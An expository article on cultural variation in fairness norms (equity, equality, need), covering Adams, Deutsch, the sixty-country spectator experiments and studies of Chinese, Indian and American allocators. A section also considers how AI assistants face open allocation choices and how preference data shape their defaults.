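# Fairness norms across cultures and how AI assistants should handle disagreement about them

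## What do equity, equality and need mean, and when must an AI assistant choose between them?

An allocation norm is a rule about how people ought to divide a benefit or a burden. The three that social psychologists and economists have studied most are equity, equality and need. Under equity, each person's share is proportional to their contribution; under equality, everyone gets the same share; and under need, those who lack more get more. (In political speech, "equity" often means extra help for disadvantaged groups, but here it means proportional shares.) People disagree, both between and within societies, about which norm should apply in a given case. This disagreement is now a practical matter for companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because users ask these assistants to divide things.

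Three workers share a bonus of 900. Ana did 60% of the work, Ben 30% and Carl 10%, and Carl has a medical bill to pay. Equity divides the bonus in proportion to work, so Ana gets 540, Ben 270 and Carl 90. Equality gives each of them 300. To divide it by need, someone must first decide how large the need is and how much of it the bonus should meet. If Carl's bill is 300, the group might pay that first and split the remaining 600 evenly, which gives Ana and Ben 200 each and Carl 500. Depending on the division chosen, Ana gets between 200 and 540 for the same work.

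### Adams's equity theory and Deutsch's alternative

J. Stacy Adams, a researcher at General Electric, gave equity its best-known psychological form. In *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, Adams (1963) called what a person brings to an exchange "inputs" and what they receive "outcomes". Inputs include effort, education, seniority, age and social status, provided the person who has them thinks they deserve a return. In the usual statement of the theory, repeated in *Old faces, new places* (Bolino and Turnley, 2008), people compare their own ratio of outcomes to inputs with other people's and try to restore the balance when the ratios are unequal. The 540/270/90 division passes this test because each worker gets 9 for every percentage point of the work. Under an equal split, Ana gets 5 per point and Carl gets 30. Adams would expect Ana to feel cheated and Carl to feel uneasy, though less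 strongly, because people can attribute some overpayment to good luck.

Equity theory does not specify what counts as an input. Adams repeats a story about bank clerks in Paris who did identical work for identical wages. The clerks born in Paris were dissatisfied because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra pay. The bank's managers knew where the clerks came from but did not think it relevant. Both sides could accept equity and still disagree about whether a Parisian upbringing should count as an input.

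Morton Deutsch, a social psychologist at Columbia University's Teachers College, asked why people use equity at all. In a 1975 paper, "Equity, Equality, and Need", he argued that the norm people apply depends on the goal of their interaction. *Justice for all?* (Morris and Leung, 1999), a review of research on culture and justice, reports that he linked productivity with equity, harmony between the parties with equality, and personal welfare with need. A manager who wants Ana to work as hard next quarter has a reason to pay her 540. Three friends who run a market stall, and want to keep running it together, may well take 300 each. If Carl cannot otherwise afford an operation, giving him 500 starts to look like the obvious choice, more so if the three are siblings, since the relationship between people also affects which norm they apply. On this account, some disputes about fairness are disputes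 about the purpose of the bonus.

Deutsch's own later experiments gave little support to the idea that equity serves productivity. Zuckert (1986) describes them in a review of Deutsch's book *Distributive Justice*. Groups of Columbia students did the same simple tasks under winner-take-all, proportional or equal pay, and they produced about as much under equal pay as under proportional pay. They still preferred the proportional system, by a small margin over equality and a larger one over need. The stakes were low and the students had similar abilities, so the result may not hold for a job that depends on one person's rare skill.

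In a memoir, Deutsch recalled that preparing the 1975 paper and a companion piece left him dissatisfied with equity theory, then the dominant approach in the field. According to Coleman (2018), in *Ten Major Scientific Contributions*, Deutsch objected that researchers stressed equity at the expense of other principles and relied on Western, economic and utilitarian assumptions.

Much supports the charge. Adams thought his ideas were relevant to any social situation that involves an exchange, and his examples run from husband and wife to "Man and his God". Others went further. Deutsch (1982), in *A „méltányosság elmélet” kritikai áttekintése*, a critical review of equity theory published in Hungarian, notes that Elaine Walster and her colleagues had applied it to lovers, to bystanders at emergencies and to the decisions of juries and judges. But Adams did not think that everyone pays by output.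 In the 1963 article he wrote that the American attitude toward work and reward was "by no means universal", and he pointed to Japanese factories, where pay depended largely on age, education, length of service and family size, and hardly at all on productivity. He took the comparison of inputs with outcomes to be general, but left each culture to settle what goes into it. So the charge applies mainly to the reach that he and his successors gave the theory, and much less to his view of how people everywhere set wages. Researchers were also slow to test the charge. Forty-five years after the article, Bolino and Turnley still wrote that relatively few studies had looked at whether the theory applies across cultures.

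*Equity or equality?* (2005) defends equity theory by arguing that equal division in collectivist cultures, which put the group's claims ahead of the individual's, is a subset of equity and not a separate method. This defence seems to remove most of the theory's content. If group membership counts as an input, and everyone is equally a member, then 300 each is equitable. If family size counts, as it did in those Japanese factories, then equity includes part of need as well. A rule that fits every division can't help someone decide how to divide 900. Equity is useful as a norm only when "contribution" has a narrower meaning, such as work done.

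### Three fairness views and their formulas

Economists came at the subject from another side. They asked which causes of inequality people accept, and sorted the answers into three fairness views. An egalitarian equalises whatever the cause. A meritocrat accepts inequality that comes from performance but not inequality that comes from luck. A libertarian accepts both. In 2007 Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, turned the views into formulas (their name for the meritocrat was "liberal egalitarian"). Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, restate them for two people who have together earned a total of X. Let a₁ and a₂ stand for what each person produces, and p₁ and p₂ for the price each one's product fetches, which neither person controls. Person 1's fair share is then:

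- for an egalitarian, X / 2
- for a meritocrat, X × a₁ / (a₁ + a₂)
- for a libertarian, X × a₁p₁ / (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂)

In the 2007 experiment, *a* was the amount invested and *p* was the rate of return. Each participant received a credit of 300 Norwegian kroner, about 50 dollars, and chose to invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner of it in each of two games. Each participant's investments either doubled or quadrupled, at random. The participants then met in pairs and proposed how to divide their combined earnings. The table applies the three formulas to four situations that could arise under these rules.

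| Person 1 invests | Person 2 invests | Total | Egalitarian share for person 1 | Meritocratic share | Libertarian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, doubled | 100, doubled | 600 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| 200, doubled | 200, quadrupled | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| 200, doubled | 100, quadrupled | 800 | 400 | 533 | 400 |
| 200, quadrupled | 100, doubled | 1,000 | 500 | 667 | 800 |

A single choice often doesn't show which view a person holds. Someone who splits the 1,200 evenly may be an egalitarian or a meritocrat, and someone who splits the 800 evenly may be an egalitarian or a libertarian. The three views all lead to different splits only in the last row.

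The egalitarian view is the same as the equality norm. The meritocratic and libertarian views are both versions of equity, but they differ over what counts as a contribution. If doing 60% of the work means that Ana put in 60% of the effort, and everyone's effort earned the same return, a meritocrat and a libertarian can both give her 540. If she worked no harder than Ben and Carl but brought in 60% of the revenue because she happened to have the richest clients, the libertarian still gives her 540 but the meritocrat does not. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 65,000 people in sixty countries, found that the popularity of these views varies a great deal by country.

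None of the formulas includes need, so Carl's medical bill makes no difference to his share under the egalitarian, meritocratic or libertarian rule. The 2007 experiment could not have detected a concern for need either, because participants learned each other's investments, rates of return and earnings, but nothing about each other's circumstances. The omission is a choice of research design. *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations* (Fehr and Wu, 2026) lists need as a fairness ideal alongside equality, merit and entitlement. Reported numbers of egalitarians and meritocrats in a country therefore come from a classification that had no category for people who would look first at who is worst off.

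### Norms, preferences, wishes and beliefs

Suppose Ana argues for 540. She may believe that pay should follow work, which is a norm. She may want the money, which is self-interest. She may be sure that she did 60% of the work while Ben would put her share at 45%, which is a disagreement about a fact. If someone gives her the 900 to divide, her choice shows her preference, which can combine all of these with other concerns. For example, she might settle for 400 because a quarrel would lose the group its next contract.

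Disagreements about inequality often come from different beliefs about its causes, even among people who share a fairness norm. Almås and colleagues point out that two meritocrats who look at the same income gap will reach opposite verdicts if one attributes it to luck and the other to performance. These beliefs may also lean toward the believer's interest. In the sixty-country data, richer and better-educated people were less inclined to agree that the rich are rich because they have been more selfish. That pattern fits self-serving bias, though people at different incomes also see different things, which could help explain it.

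Self-interest is harder to separate out, and the formulas help here. In the model of Cappelen and colleagues a person weighs money against the discomfort of departing from the fair share. Call the person's own take y, the share that the person thinks fair m, and the weight the person puts on fairness β. In a simplified form, the person chooses y to make

y − β (y − m)² / 2X

as large as possible, and the answer is y = m + X/β. So the person takes the fair share plus something extra, and the extra shrinks as β grows. Two people with the same m can behave quite differently because their β differs. The participants, 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school, offered their partners 27.1% of the total on average, and 31% of the offers left the partner with nothing. Seventy-five of the 96 offered less than any of the three views would require. Behind these offers the statistical model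 found 43.5% egalitarians, 38.1% meritocrats and 18.4% libertarians, although only 27% of the offers were even splits. According to the estimates, a student of middling β who believed in an even split of 1,000 kroner would have offered about 350.

The other way to deal with self-interest is to remove it by studying impartial spectators, who divide money between other people and gain nothing from the choice, unlike stakeholders, who keep some of the money they divide. Almås and colleagues describe a study that put the same Norwegian 15-year-olds in both positions. As spectators, they chose whether to equalise the earnings of two other people, one of whom had earned three times as much as the other. Those from the poorest and least educated families equalised more often. As stakeholders, they each divided 100 kroner with a partner. Each of the two had earned half the money, so all three views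 called for an equal split. Family background made no difference to how much the participants gave away, so this result alone would not have revealed their disagreement about fairness.

Cappelen and colleagues object that spectators never have to show that they would act on the ideal they endorse, which may make the results very sensitive to how the experimenter words the problem. Fehr and Wu list measuring a person's ideal (m) together with the weight they give it under temptation (β) as one of the field's unsolved problems.

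### Where an assistant meets the choice

Often the user has already chosen the rule. If they ask the assistant to "split this bonus in proportion to hours," it only has to do the arithmetic. The assistant has to choose when the request leaves the rule open and the answer contains a number or a ranking.

Suppose four people ask an AI assistant how to split a dinner bill. Dividing it evenly follows equality, charging each person for what they ordered comes closest to equity, and charging the student among them less follows need. When a manager uploads sales figures and asks for fair bonuses, the assistant's choice of which column to sort by determines whether luck with clients counts. When a widower asks for advice on his will, equity could favour the daughter who nursed her mother for six years, while need could favour the one with a disabled child and no savings. If a charity wants 200 applicants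 for aid ranked by need, someone must decide whether that means the lowest income, the largest debt or the most dependants, and some funds also want to reward effort.

An assistant can ask which rule the user wants, or work out the figures under several. But it isn't practical to ask every time a group splits a bill, and when the assistant is processing a batch of applications, there may be nobody to ask. The assistant is close to a spectator because it gains nothing from the division, but the person describing the case is very often a stakeholder. For example, a brother who says his sister "visited Mum now and then" is also telling the assistant what he believes, and perhaps what he wants.

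An assistant's default behavior depends partly on preference data, which are human judgments about which of several AI answers is better. A developer shows a rater two answers to the same request, say one that divides the 900 by work done and one that divides it equally, and the rater picks one. The developer uses many such picks to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The standard method fits the scores so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are the two scores. If 70% of raters prefer the equity answer, its score should be about 0.85 higher than the other's. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score well, which makes it favor the equity answer for everyone who asks, including the 30% who preferred the equal split. The data typically record which answer won but not why,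 so a rater who believes in equity and a rater who merely thought Carl was a shirker both raise the equity answer's score.

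## How do people in sixty countries divide money between two strangers?

Raters in Oslo and raters in Shanghai who saw the same two answers about Ana's bonus would probably pick the equity answer at different rates. The broadest evidence for this comes from *Fairness Across the World*, a sixty-country study by the economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden, which *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in September 2026. They asked people to divide a few dollars between two strangers, and found that people in different countries disagree largely about whether it is fair for one person to end up richer through luck.

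### The first version, in the United States and Norway

Americans live with far more income inequality than Norwegians do, and their government does less to reduce it. The two populations may have different fairness norms, but they may also have different beliefs about what causes inequality and what it costs to reduce it. To hold these beliefs constant, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), gave people in both countries the same decision and told them where the inequality came from and what it would cost to change it.

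The researchers hired 1,334 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and matched their completed assignments into 2,001 pairs. In each pair, one worker provisionally earned 6 dollars and the other nothing. Then 1,000 impartial spectators in each country decided whether to move money from the winner to the loser. Some spectators heard that a lottery had picked the winner, and others heard that the winner had been more productive. A third group also judged lottery winners, but the winner lost two dollars for every dollar the loser received.

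Several details kept other motives from affecting the spectators' choices. The workers had not known the pay in advance, so spectators had no reason to think that the prize had made anyone work harder. The workers also never learned what they had provisionally earned, so nobody would feel robbed when a spectator moved money. In a follow-up, telling some spectators that the workers did know who had won the lottery made almost no difference to their choices. The spectators did not know the workers' nationality.

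The main outcome was implemented inequality, the difference between the two workers' final shares divided by their total. It is 0 for an equal split and 1 when one worker gets everything. Across all three conditions, it averaged 0.43 in the United States and 0.24 in Norway. This difference between the countries is larger than the political difference within either one. The average was 0.51 for Americans who would vote Republican and 0.40 for other Americans, compared with 0.32 for Norwegians who would vote for a right-wing party and 0.19 for other Norwegians. Right-wing Norwegians therefore divided the money more equally, on average, than non-Republican Americans.

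People in both countries accepted more inequality when the winner had been more productive than when a lottery chose the winner. Average inequality was higher by 0.195 in the United States and 0.152 in Norway. Adding a cost to redistribution, so that equalising meant destroying 2 of the 6 dollars, raised inequality by only 0.011 in the United States and 0.049 in Norway, and neither increase was statistically significant.

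### The same decision in sixty countries

For the larger study, the researchers added their experiment to the Gallup World Poll, which surveys representative samples of national populations. They ran it in 2018 in sixty countries with about 80% of the world's people. Almås and colleagues report 65,800 respondents, at least 1,000 in each country, with larger samples in China (over 3,600), India (3,000) and Russia (2,000). The workers again came from Mechanical Turk, and the same pool served every country. The researchers replaced the 6 dollars with a sum of similar purchasing power in each country.

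Each spectator decided how to divide money between two workers. According to the study's public registration by Almås and colleagues, the workers knew that a third party would decide their pay, apart from a small participation fee, and the spectators knew that their answer, unlike one in an ordinary survey, would have consequences for real people. A computer randomly assigned each spectator to the luck, merit or costly-redistribution treatment, and each spectator then had three options.

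| The spectator's choice | Luck or merit: winner and loser get | Costly redistribution: winner and loser get | Implemented inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | 6.00 and 0 | 6.00 and 0 | 1 |
| Redistribute some | 4.50 and 1.50 | 3.60 and 1.20 | 0.5 |
| Equalise | 3.00 and 3.00 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 0 |

Implemented inequality is |x − y| / (x + y), where x and y are the two final payments. For the middle option this gives (4.50 − 1.50) / 6 = 0.5, and in the costly treatment (3.60 − 1.20) / 4.80 = 0.5. The researchers chose the amounts so that each option has the same score in all three treatments. The score doesn't count the money that disappears, so a spectator who equalises at 2 dollars each scores 0, the same as one who equalises at 3 dollars each.

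This menu is much coarser than the earlier one, which let spectators move money in one-dollar steps when redistribution was free. The earlier menu also let them give the loser more than the winner, but fewer than 1% of the American and Norwegian spectators did, so dropping that option loses little.

*A global geography of justice*, the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore's account of the working paper, gives average global inequality as 0.366 for luck, 0.678 for merit and 0.417 for costly redistribution. On average, the lottery winner kept about $4.10 and the loser got $1.90. When the winner had been more productive, the winner kept about $5.03 and the loser got $0.97. Merit raised inequality by 0.312, and the cost of redistribution raised it by 0.051, about a sixth as much. People in only about a third of the sixty countries accepted more inequality when reducing it was costly.

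These averages do not show how many people hold each fairness view. An average of 0.366 could mean that 37% of spectators left everything with the winner or that 73% chose the middle option, with the rest equalising in either case.

### How to count egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians

Each spectator made only one choice, so we can't tell which view a particular spectator holds. Someone who equalised after a lottery may be an egalitarian or a meritocrat. But the researchers assigned the treatments at random, so they can compare the groups. Suppose that in some country 70% of spectators accept the inequality when it comes from merit and 20% when it comes from luck.

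- The 20% who accept inequality from luck are the libertarians.
- The 30% who equalise even after merit are the egalitarians.
- The meritocrats are the difference between the two accepting groups, 70% − 20% = 50%.

The subtraction assumes that the two groups were alike before they saw their treatments. Random assignment makes them alike on average, but in a country with 1,000 respondents each group has only about 330 people. By the usual formula for the difference between two shares, chance alone could move that 50% by six or seven points in either direction. A small difference between two countries' shares of meritocrats is therefore weak evidence that the countries differ.

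It also depends on nobody accepting inequality from luck but rejecting it from merit. A person might do so because they think a lottery treats both workers alike, while pay by performance punishes the slower worker for something that worker can't help. If 5% of the country held this view, they would be counted in both the 20% who accept the lottery result and the 30% who equalise after merit. The true shares would then be 15% libertarians, 55% meritocrats and 25% egalitarians. If any number of people might hold this view, then knowing that 70% accept inequality from merit and 20% accept it from luck shows only that between 50% and 70% of the population are meritocrats.

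Researchers also have to decide what counts as accepting an inequality. In the US and Norway study, Almås and colleagues counted as libertarians only those who left the lucky worker with all 6 dollars. People who moved some money but still left the lucky worker with more went into a residual category. The table gives their estimates and the shares of equal splits on which they are based.

| | Equalised after luck | Equalised after merit (egalitarians) | Meritocrats | Libertarians | Other |
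|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.5% | 15.3% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 17.8% |
| Norway | 78.4% | 35.6% | 42.5% | 13.8% | 8.1% |

The United States and Norway have about the same share of meritocrats (the difference is not statistically significant), but the United States has twice as many libertarians as Norway and half as many egalitarians. Under a looser definition that counts anyone who leaves the lucky worker ahead as a libertarian, the American share of libertarians would be about 46%.

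Many people may fall between the three views. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University, but had each student decide about all three kinds of pair so that they could classify individuals. They found 9.9% egalitarians, 22.7% meritocrats and 23.2% libertarians, while the remaining 44.3% fitted none of the three views. Many of this last group took more from a lucky winner than from a productive one, but still let the lucky winner keep more than the loser. Preuss and colleagues call such views weakly meritocratic. MBA students are an unusual group, and the share that fits no type is much smaller in samples of the American public. Still, a weak meritocrat in the sixty-country study might choose 4.50 and 1.50 after a lottery and 6 and 0 after a contest. Under the looser definition,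 that person would add to the count of libertarians, even though the source of the inequality matters to them.

The label "meritocrat" can also mislead. Under the formula in the previous section, a meritocrat pays people in proportion to what they produced. Spectators could not do that here, because they learned which worker had been more productive but not by how much. If the winner did 60% of the work, the proportional payments are 3.60 and 2.40 dollars, and the closest option on the menu is the equal split. A spectator who believed strictly in proportional shares and imagined a narrow win could therefore choose 3 dollars each and be counted as an egalitarian. Leaving everything with the winner is the closest option only if the winner did more than 87.5% of the work. Yet the average spectator gave the more productive worker about 84% of the money, which would be proportional if that worker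 had produced about five times as much as the other. Two people doing the same short task seldom differ by that much, so the merit treatment seems to measure willingness to reward the winner more than it measures belief in exactly proportional shares.

Finally, the method assumes that people who leave the money alone think the division is fair. *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2023) challenges this assumption for China.

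### Where countries differ

Averaged over the three treatments, Norwegians left the least inequality of any country and the Chinese left the most, according to *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Science Norway's interview with Tungodden. Urban (2025) reports in *Fair or Unfair?* that adults in Norway and Shanghai also differ when the money is for children.

Countries differ a good deal from the average, though. In a draft presentation from October 2020, Almås and colleagues ranked the sixty countries for each treatment. The ranks below are only roughly right, because the average effects they report have changed somewhat since then and countries with adjacent ranks are often too close to separate. In the first two columns of ranks, 1 is the country where people left the least inequality. In the last column, 1 is the country where replacing luck with merit made the smallest difference.

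| Country | Luck | Merit | Difference between merit and luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 54 |
| Switzerland | 8 | 22 | 49 |
| Malawi | 16 | 3 | 24 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| Uganda | 57 | 48 | 5 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

Norwegians equalise more than anyone else after a lottery, in line with their country's egalitarian reputation, but they equalise much less when the winner has earned the money. Tungodden therefore calls Norway meritocratic, and mentions that few Norwegian sports fans complain about their star athletes' pay. The Swiss show a similar but weaker pattern.

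Among the sixty countries, Americans are near the middle in their tolerance of inequality caused by luck, though they seem very tolerant next to Norwegians. They stand out for how much they let the more productive worker keep. Only people in China, Estonia and Vietnam left more inequality when earnings were based on merit.

The source of the inequality made the least difference in China and India, which Tungodden names as the countries where the libertarian view was most common. The Chinese left a great deal of inequality whatever its source, but Indians were close to the middle of the ranking when the winner had been more productive. Bangladesh also has a small difference between merit and luck, but for nearly the opposite reason to China's, because Bangladeshis equalised more than anyone else when the winner had been more productive. A researcher who looked only at the effect of merit would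 see few meritocrats in both Bangladesh and China, and would miss that Bangladesh leans toward the egalitarian view and China toward the libertarian one.

Low-income countries also differ from one another. Malawians left little inequality in either treatment, while Ugandans left a lot in both. A survey in Lilongwe would therefore be a poor basis for guessing the fairness norm of someone in Kampala, even though both cities are in poor African countries.

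### What goes with a meritocratic view

Differences between countries correlate most clearly with income per head. In the 2020 draft, the share of meritocrats rises with a country's income, but sensitivity to the cost of redistribution does not. When redistribution had no cost, people outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, left more inequality than people inside it when the inequality came from luck, but less when it came from merit. Within countries, too, richer people are more meritocratic than poorer people, according to Almås and colleagues' review of the field.

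In *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the published article, Almås also reports that meritocratic views are most common in democracies that are richer, more equal and more individualistic. These features tend to occur together, and sixty countries are too few to separate them with much confidence. Egypt and Jordan are exceptions. They are neither rich nor Western, but in the 2020 ranking their people were among the five most averse to inequality from luck, and merit changed their choices more than it changed Americans'. Spain, a fairly rich democracy, ranks 46th on aversion to inequality from luck. The meritocratic view is broadly most common in Western countries, but whether a country is Western is a poor predictor of what its people will choose.

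People in more unequal societies leave more inequality between the two strangers in the experiment, and the same holds when the researchers compare regions. Perhaps people come to accept the inequality they grow up with, or perhaps people who accept inequality vote for governments that do little about it. Tungodden says the researchers cannot tell which comes first.

In the sixty countries, people who left less inequality between the two workers when dividing 6 dollars also wanted more redistribution by their government. Their beliefs about why the rich are rich were also related to how much redistribution they wanted, but were uncorrelated with their choices in the experiment. This supports the researchers' claim that the experiment measures something other than beliefs about the economy.

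The word "luck" may not describe how every participant sees the lottery. Tungodden points out that people in some cultures do not believe in luck and see a meaning in every event. They may think the lottery winner was supposed to get the money. If so, leaving the money with the winner reflects their belief about lotteries, and they may still reject any inequality they consider accidental.

### What a choice between two strangers leaves out

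Like the participants in the 2007 Norwegian experiment, the spectators learned nothing about anyone's circumstances, so the study cannot measure how many people would put need first. Some spectators may have split the money equally because that is the safest choice when you don't know who is worse off, and the method counts them as egalitarians. They might have divided the 900 unequally if they had heard about Carl's medical bill.

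The two workers were also strangers to the spectator and to each other. The study deliberately used the same anonymous pairs everywhere so that countries could be compared, but this removed most of Deutsch's reasons for choosing one norm over another. The workers had no friendship to protect and no joint project to continue, and because the task was over, rewarding the better worker could not make them work harder. Someone who leaves 6 dollars with a stranger on Mechanical Turk might still insist on equal shares among siblings, and these data can't show whether they would.

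The study also had only two workers. A single number can describe how unequally a fixed sum is divided between two people, but not among three. Economists usually measure inequality in larger groups with the Gini coefficient, which is equivalent to the researchers' measure when there are two people. When three people share a fixed total, the coefficient depends only on the gap between the largest and smallest shares. Ana, Ben and Carl could receive 540, 270 and 90, or 450, 450 and nothing, or 600, 150 and 150. The gap is 450 each time, so the Gini coefficient is the same for all three divisions, although Carl would care which one was chosen.

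## Do collectivist cultures prefer equality or need to equity?

Chinese spectators left more inequality between the two strangers than spectators in any other of the sixty countries. This result fits poorly with an older and better-known account of how fairness norms vary, which holds that people in individualist societies, who think of themselves mainly as separate persons, reward contribution, while people in collectivist societies share equally. China is the usual example of a collectivist society. The account could still be right about friends and colleagues, whom the sixty-country study left out, and some of the best evidence for it comes from studies of friends. As a general rule, though, it is poorly supported. Adamovic (2022) writes in *The cultural influence on employees' preferences for reward allocation rules* that most earlier research predicted this pattern but could not confirm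 it.

### Scores for whole countries

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, gave researchers a way to compare countries on such traits. In 1980 he published an analysis of IBM employees' answers to questions about values in dozens of countries. He averaged the answers by country and looked for questions on which the averages rose and fell together. According to Morris and Leung, two of the resulting scores have been the most influential. Individualism-collectivism runs from highly individualistic societies such as the United States to highly collectivistic ones such as China. Power distance runs from egalitarian societies such as Sweden to hierarchical ones such as India.

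These scores are averages, so they are a poor guide to individuals. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another lean collectivist, the two countries will have clearly different scores, but guessing a person's outlook from their nationality would still be wrong 40% of the time. Some scores are uncertain even for whole countries. Buzea's *Distributive Justice Preferences and Cultural Factors in Romania* reports that Hofstede estimated Romania's power distance at 90, on a scale that runs to roughly 100, while a 2005 Gallup poll put it at 33.

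Researchers who attribute their results to culture usually haven't measured it. Silva and Caetano (2016), in *Organizational Justice Across Cultures*, reviewed 74 papers on fairness at work. Only 19% of the empirical studies measured any cultural variable, and 53% used nationality as a stand-in for culture. Nearly half covered just two countries, often China and the United States. A difference between Chinese and American students may well come from collectivism, but the two countries also differ in income, schooling and government, and comparing only two countries can't show which of these factors is responsible.

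### How Chinese allocators treat their friends

Much of the support for the claim that collectivist cultures prefer equality to equity goes back to Kwok Leung and Michael Bond. In their 1982 paper, *How Chinese and Americans Reward Task-Related Contributions*, they gave Chinese and American participants a story about a class project in which one member either helped the group to finish or got in its way. The Chinese and American participants agreed about how much the member had contributed. Both rewarded the helpful member and punished the unhelpful one, but the Chinese participants did so more mildly. Leung and Bond thought this moderation served to protect harmony in the group.

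Moderation is not the same as equal sharing. A simple way to see the difference is to mix the two norms. If a group has n members and person i did a share cᵢ of the work, give that person this share of the money:

sᵢ = k cᵢ + (1 − k) / n

This is equity when k is 1 and equality when k is 0. With k at one half, Ana, Ben and Carl get 420, 285 and 195 of their 900, so more work still earns more pay. The Chinese participants of 1982 behaved as if their k was lower than the Americans' but above 0. Later summaries can obscure this. For example, *Fairness in Allocation Decisions* (Hassan and Ahmed, 2019) cites the study among those that found a much higher preference for equality outside the United States.

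Two years later, Leung and Bond tested whether it mattered if the other person belonged to the allocator's in-group, the people the allocator counts as part of their own group. According to Morris and Leung's summary, the Chinese participants generally divided by contribution with out-group members, much as North Americans did, but with in-group members their choice depended on how much work they had done themselves. The table shows how this works when two people divide 100.

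| Allocator's share of the work | Partner gets under equity | Partner gets under equality | What Chinese allocators tended to follow with in-group partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 50 | Equality |
| 30% | 70 | 50 | Equity |

In both cases they followed the norm that gave the partner more. Someone committed to equality would have split the money evenly both times, so the pattern looks more like generosity toward someone close.

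Hui, Triandis and Yee (1991) measured generosity and equal sharing separately. Their Chinese and American participants imagined dividing money between themselves and either a friend or a colleague. The Chinese participants were more generous, meaning that they more often chose a division that favored the partner, especially when the partner was a friend. They also shared more equally than the Americans when the total reward was unlimited, so they could give the partner more without keeping less themselves. When the researchers adjusted for how collectivist each participant was, the Chinese tendency toward equal sharing shrank, but the tendency toward generosity did not. Collectivist attitudes may therefore explain some of the equal sharing, but something else has to explain the generosity.

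A further difficulty is that these participants had a stake in the outcome. Someone who does 70% of the work but takes only 50% of the money may just be polite, or may care more about the friend than about the other 20%. They don't necessarily think 70% would have been unfair, and they might well give 70% to the harder worker if they were dividing money between two other people.

### Indonesia, Japan, Korea and Mexico

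A 1985 study by Gerardo Marín suggests that collectivism does not lead people to share equally with those close to them. Students from Indonesia, a collectivist culture, and from the United States judged allocators from the position of a recipient. Both groups preferred an allocator who paid by contribution to one who paid equally, and Silva and Caetano report that they also considered that allocator fairer. The results were the same whether the people involved were strangers, friends or relatives.

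Studies comparing how Japanese, Korean and American participants divide rewards have produced conflicting results. Morris and Leung report that in 1988 Leung and Iwawaki found no difference among the three groups. In 1990 Kim, Park and Suzuki found that the Koreans followed equality more closely than the Japanese or the Americans, who did not differ from each other.

Silva and Caetano suggest that another of Hofstede's scores, masculinity, could account for the second result. A high score means that a society values achievement highly. Japan and the United States both count as masculine and South Korea does not, so Japan's regard for achievement may have offset its collectivism. This could be right, but Hofstede's original scheme had four scores, and once the results are known, it is easy to find one that separates the odd country from the other two. The explanation also leaves unclear why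 Leung and Iwawaki found nothing.

Some of these comparisons may have missed a real difference because they ignored group membership. Fadil, Segrest-Purkiss and colleagues took it into account in *Distributive justice in Northern Mexico and the US* (2004). Their participants decided on monetary rewards in sixteen short written cases, and Mexicans and Americans differed significantly in only one. That single difference means little, because sixteen independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Fadil and colleagues see a convergence between the United States and the factory region of northern Mexico. They may be right, but the result may not hold for the rest of Mexico.

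Views of fairness also differ between individualist countries. Hassan and Ahmed describe a comparison of Canadian and German students by Otto, Baumert and Bobocel. The Canadians thought equity was fairer than the Germans did when the benefit was material, such as money, and thought equality was fairer than the Germans did when it was symbolic, such as praise. From the common claim, we would expect little difference in either case.

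### Need in India and the United States

Studies that compared only equity with equality left out need, as the economists' three fairness views do, so their participants could not put need first. In 1984 and 1985, Virginia Murphy-Berman, John Berman and their colleagues gave Indian and American participants that option. They described a company with a bonus to distribute and potential recipients who differed in merit and need. The choice resembled the one between Ana, who did most of the work, and Carl, who has the medical bill. In both studies, Indians based their choices on need more than Americans did.

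Textbooks still teach this contrast. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Social Fairness*, a chapter in a 2025 textbook on culture and psychology, describes Americans as dividing the bonus by equity and Indians by need. A few paragraphs earlier, it defines equity as distribution based on need, so a student could easily get the result backwards.

The contrast applied to bonuses. Silva and Caetano report that when the researchers asked about a cutback instead, people in both countries did more to protect the needy recipient than the meritorious one. The Americans therefore gave need priority when someone stood to lose money, but not when someone stood to gain it. Indians and Americans may have disagreed about what a bonus is for, and much less about whether need matters.

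Leung used scarcity to explain why collectivist Indians choose need while collectivist Chinese participants share equally. Morris and Leung set out the argument, which builds on Deutsch's idea that people choose a norm to suit the goal of their interaction. Because people in India think about scarcity, protecting the recipient's well-being matters more to them than keeping the relationship harmonious. The same concern for the group therefore leads to equality in China and need in India.

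This explanation preserves the link with collectivism. But if collectivism can lead to equality, need, or (among strangers) equity, we can no longer predict which norm a society will prefer just from knowing that it is collectivist. The explanation is useful only if researchers can identify the goal in advance, and Morris and Leung acknowledge that it still needed direct tests.

In *Resource, Relationship and Scarcity in Reward Allocation in India*, Krishnan tested whether scarcity makes people choose need. She gave 76 female college students in India allocation scenarios that varied the scarcity of the resource, its type, and the relationship between allocator and recipient. The students preferred merit in some cases and need in others, depending largely on what was being divided. Scarcity had no significant effect. They rated ignoring merit as most unfair, though not by a significant margin.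 The study is evidence against the idea that a shortage of the resource being divided makes people choose need. It doesn't rule out an effect of living in a poor society, because reading about a shortage is a weak substitute for growing up among people who lack money for food or medicine.

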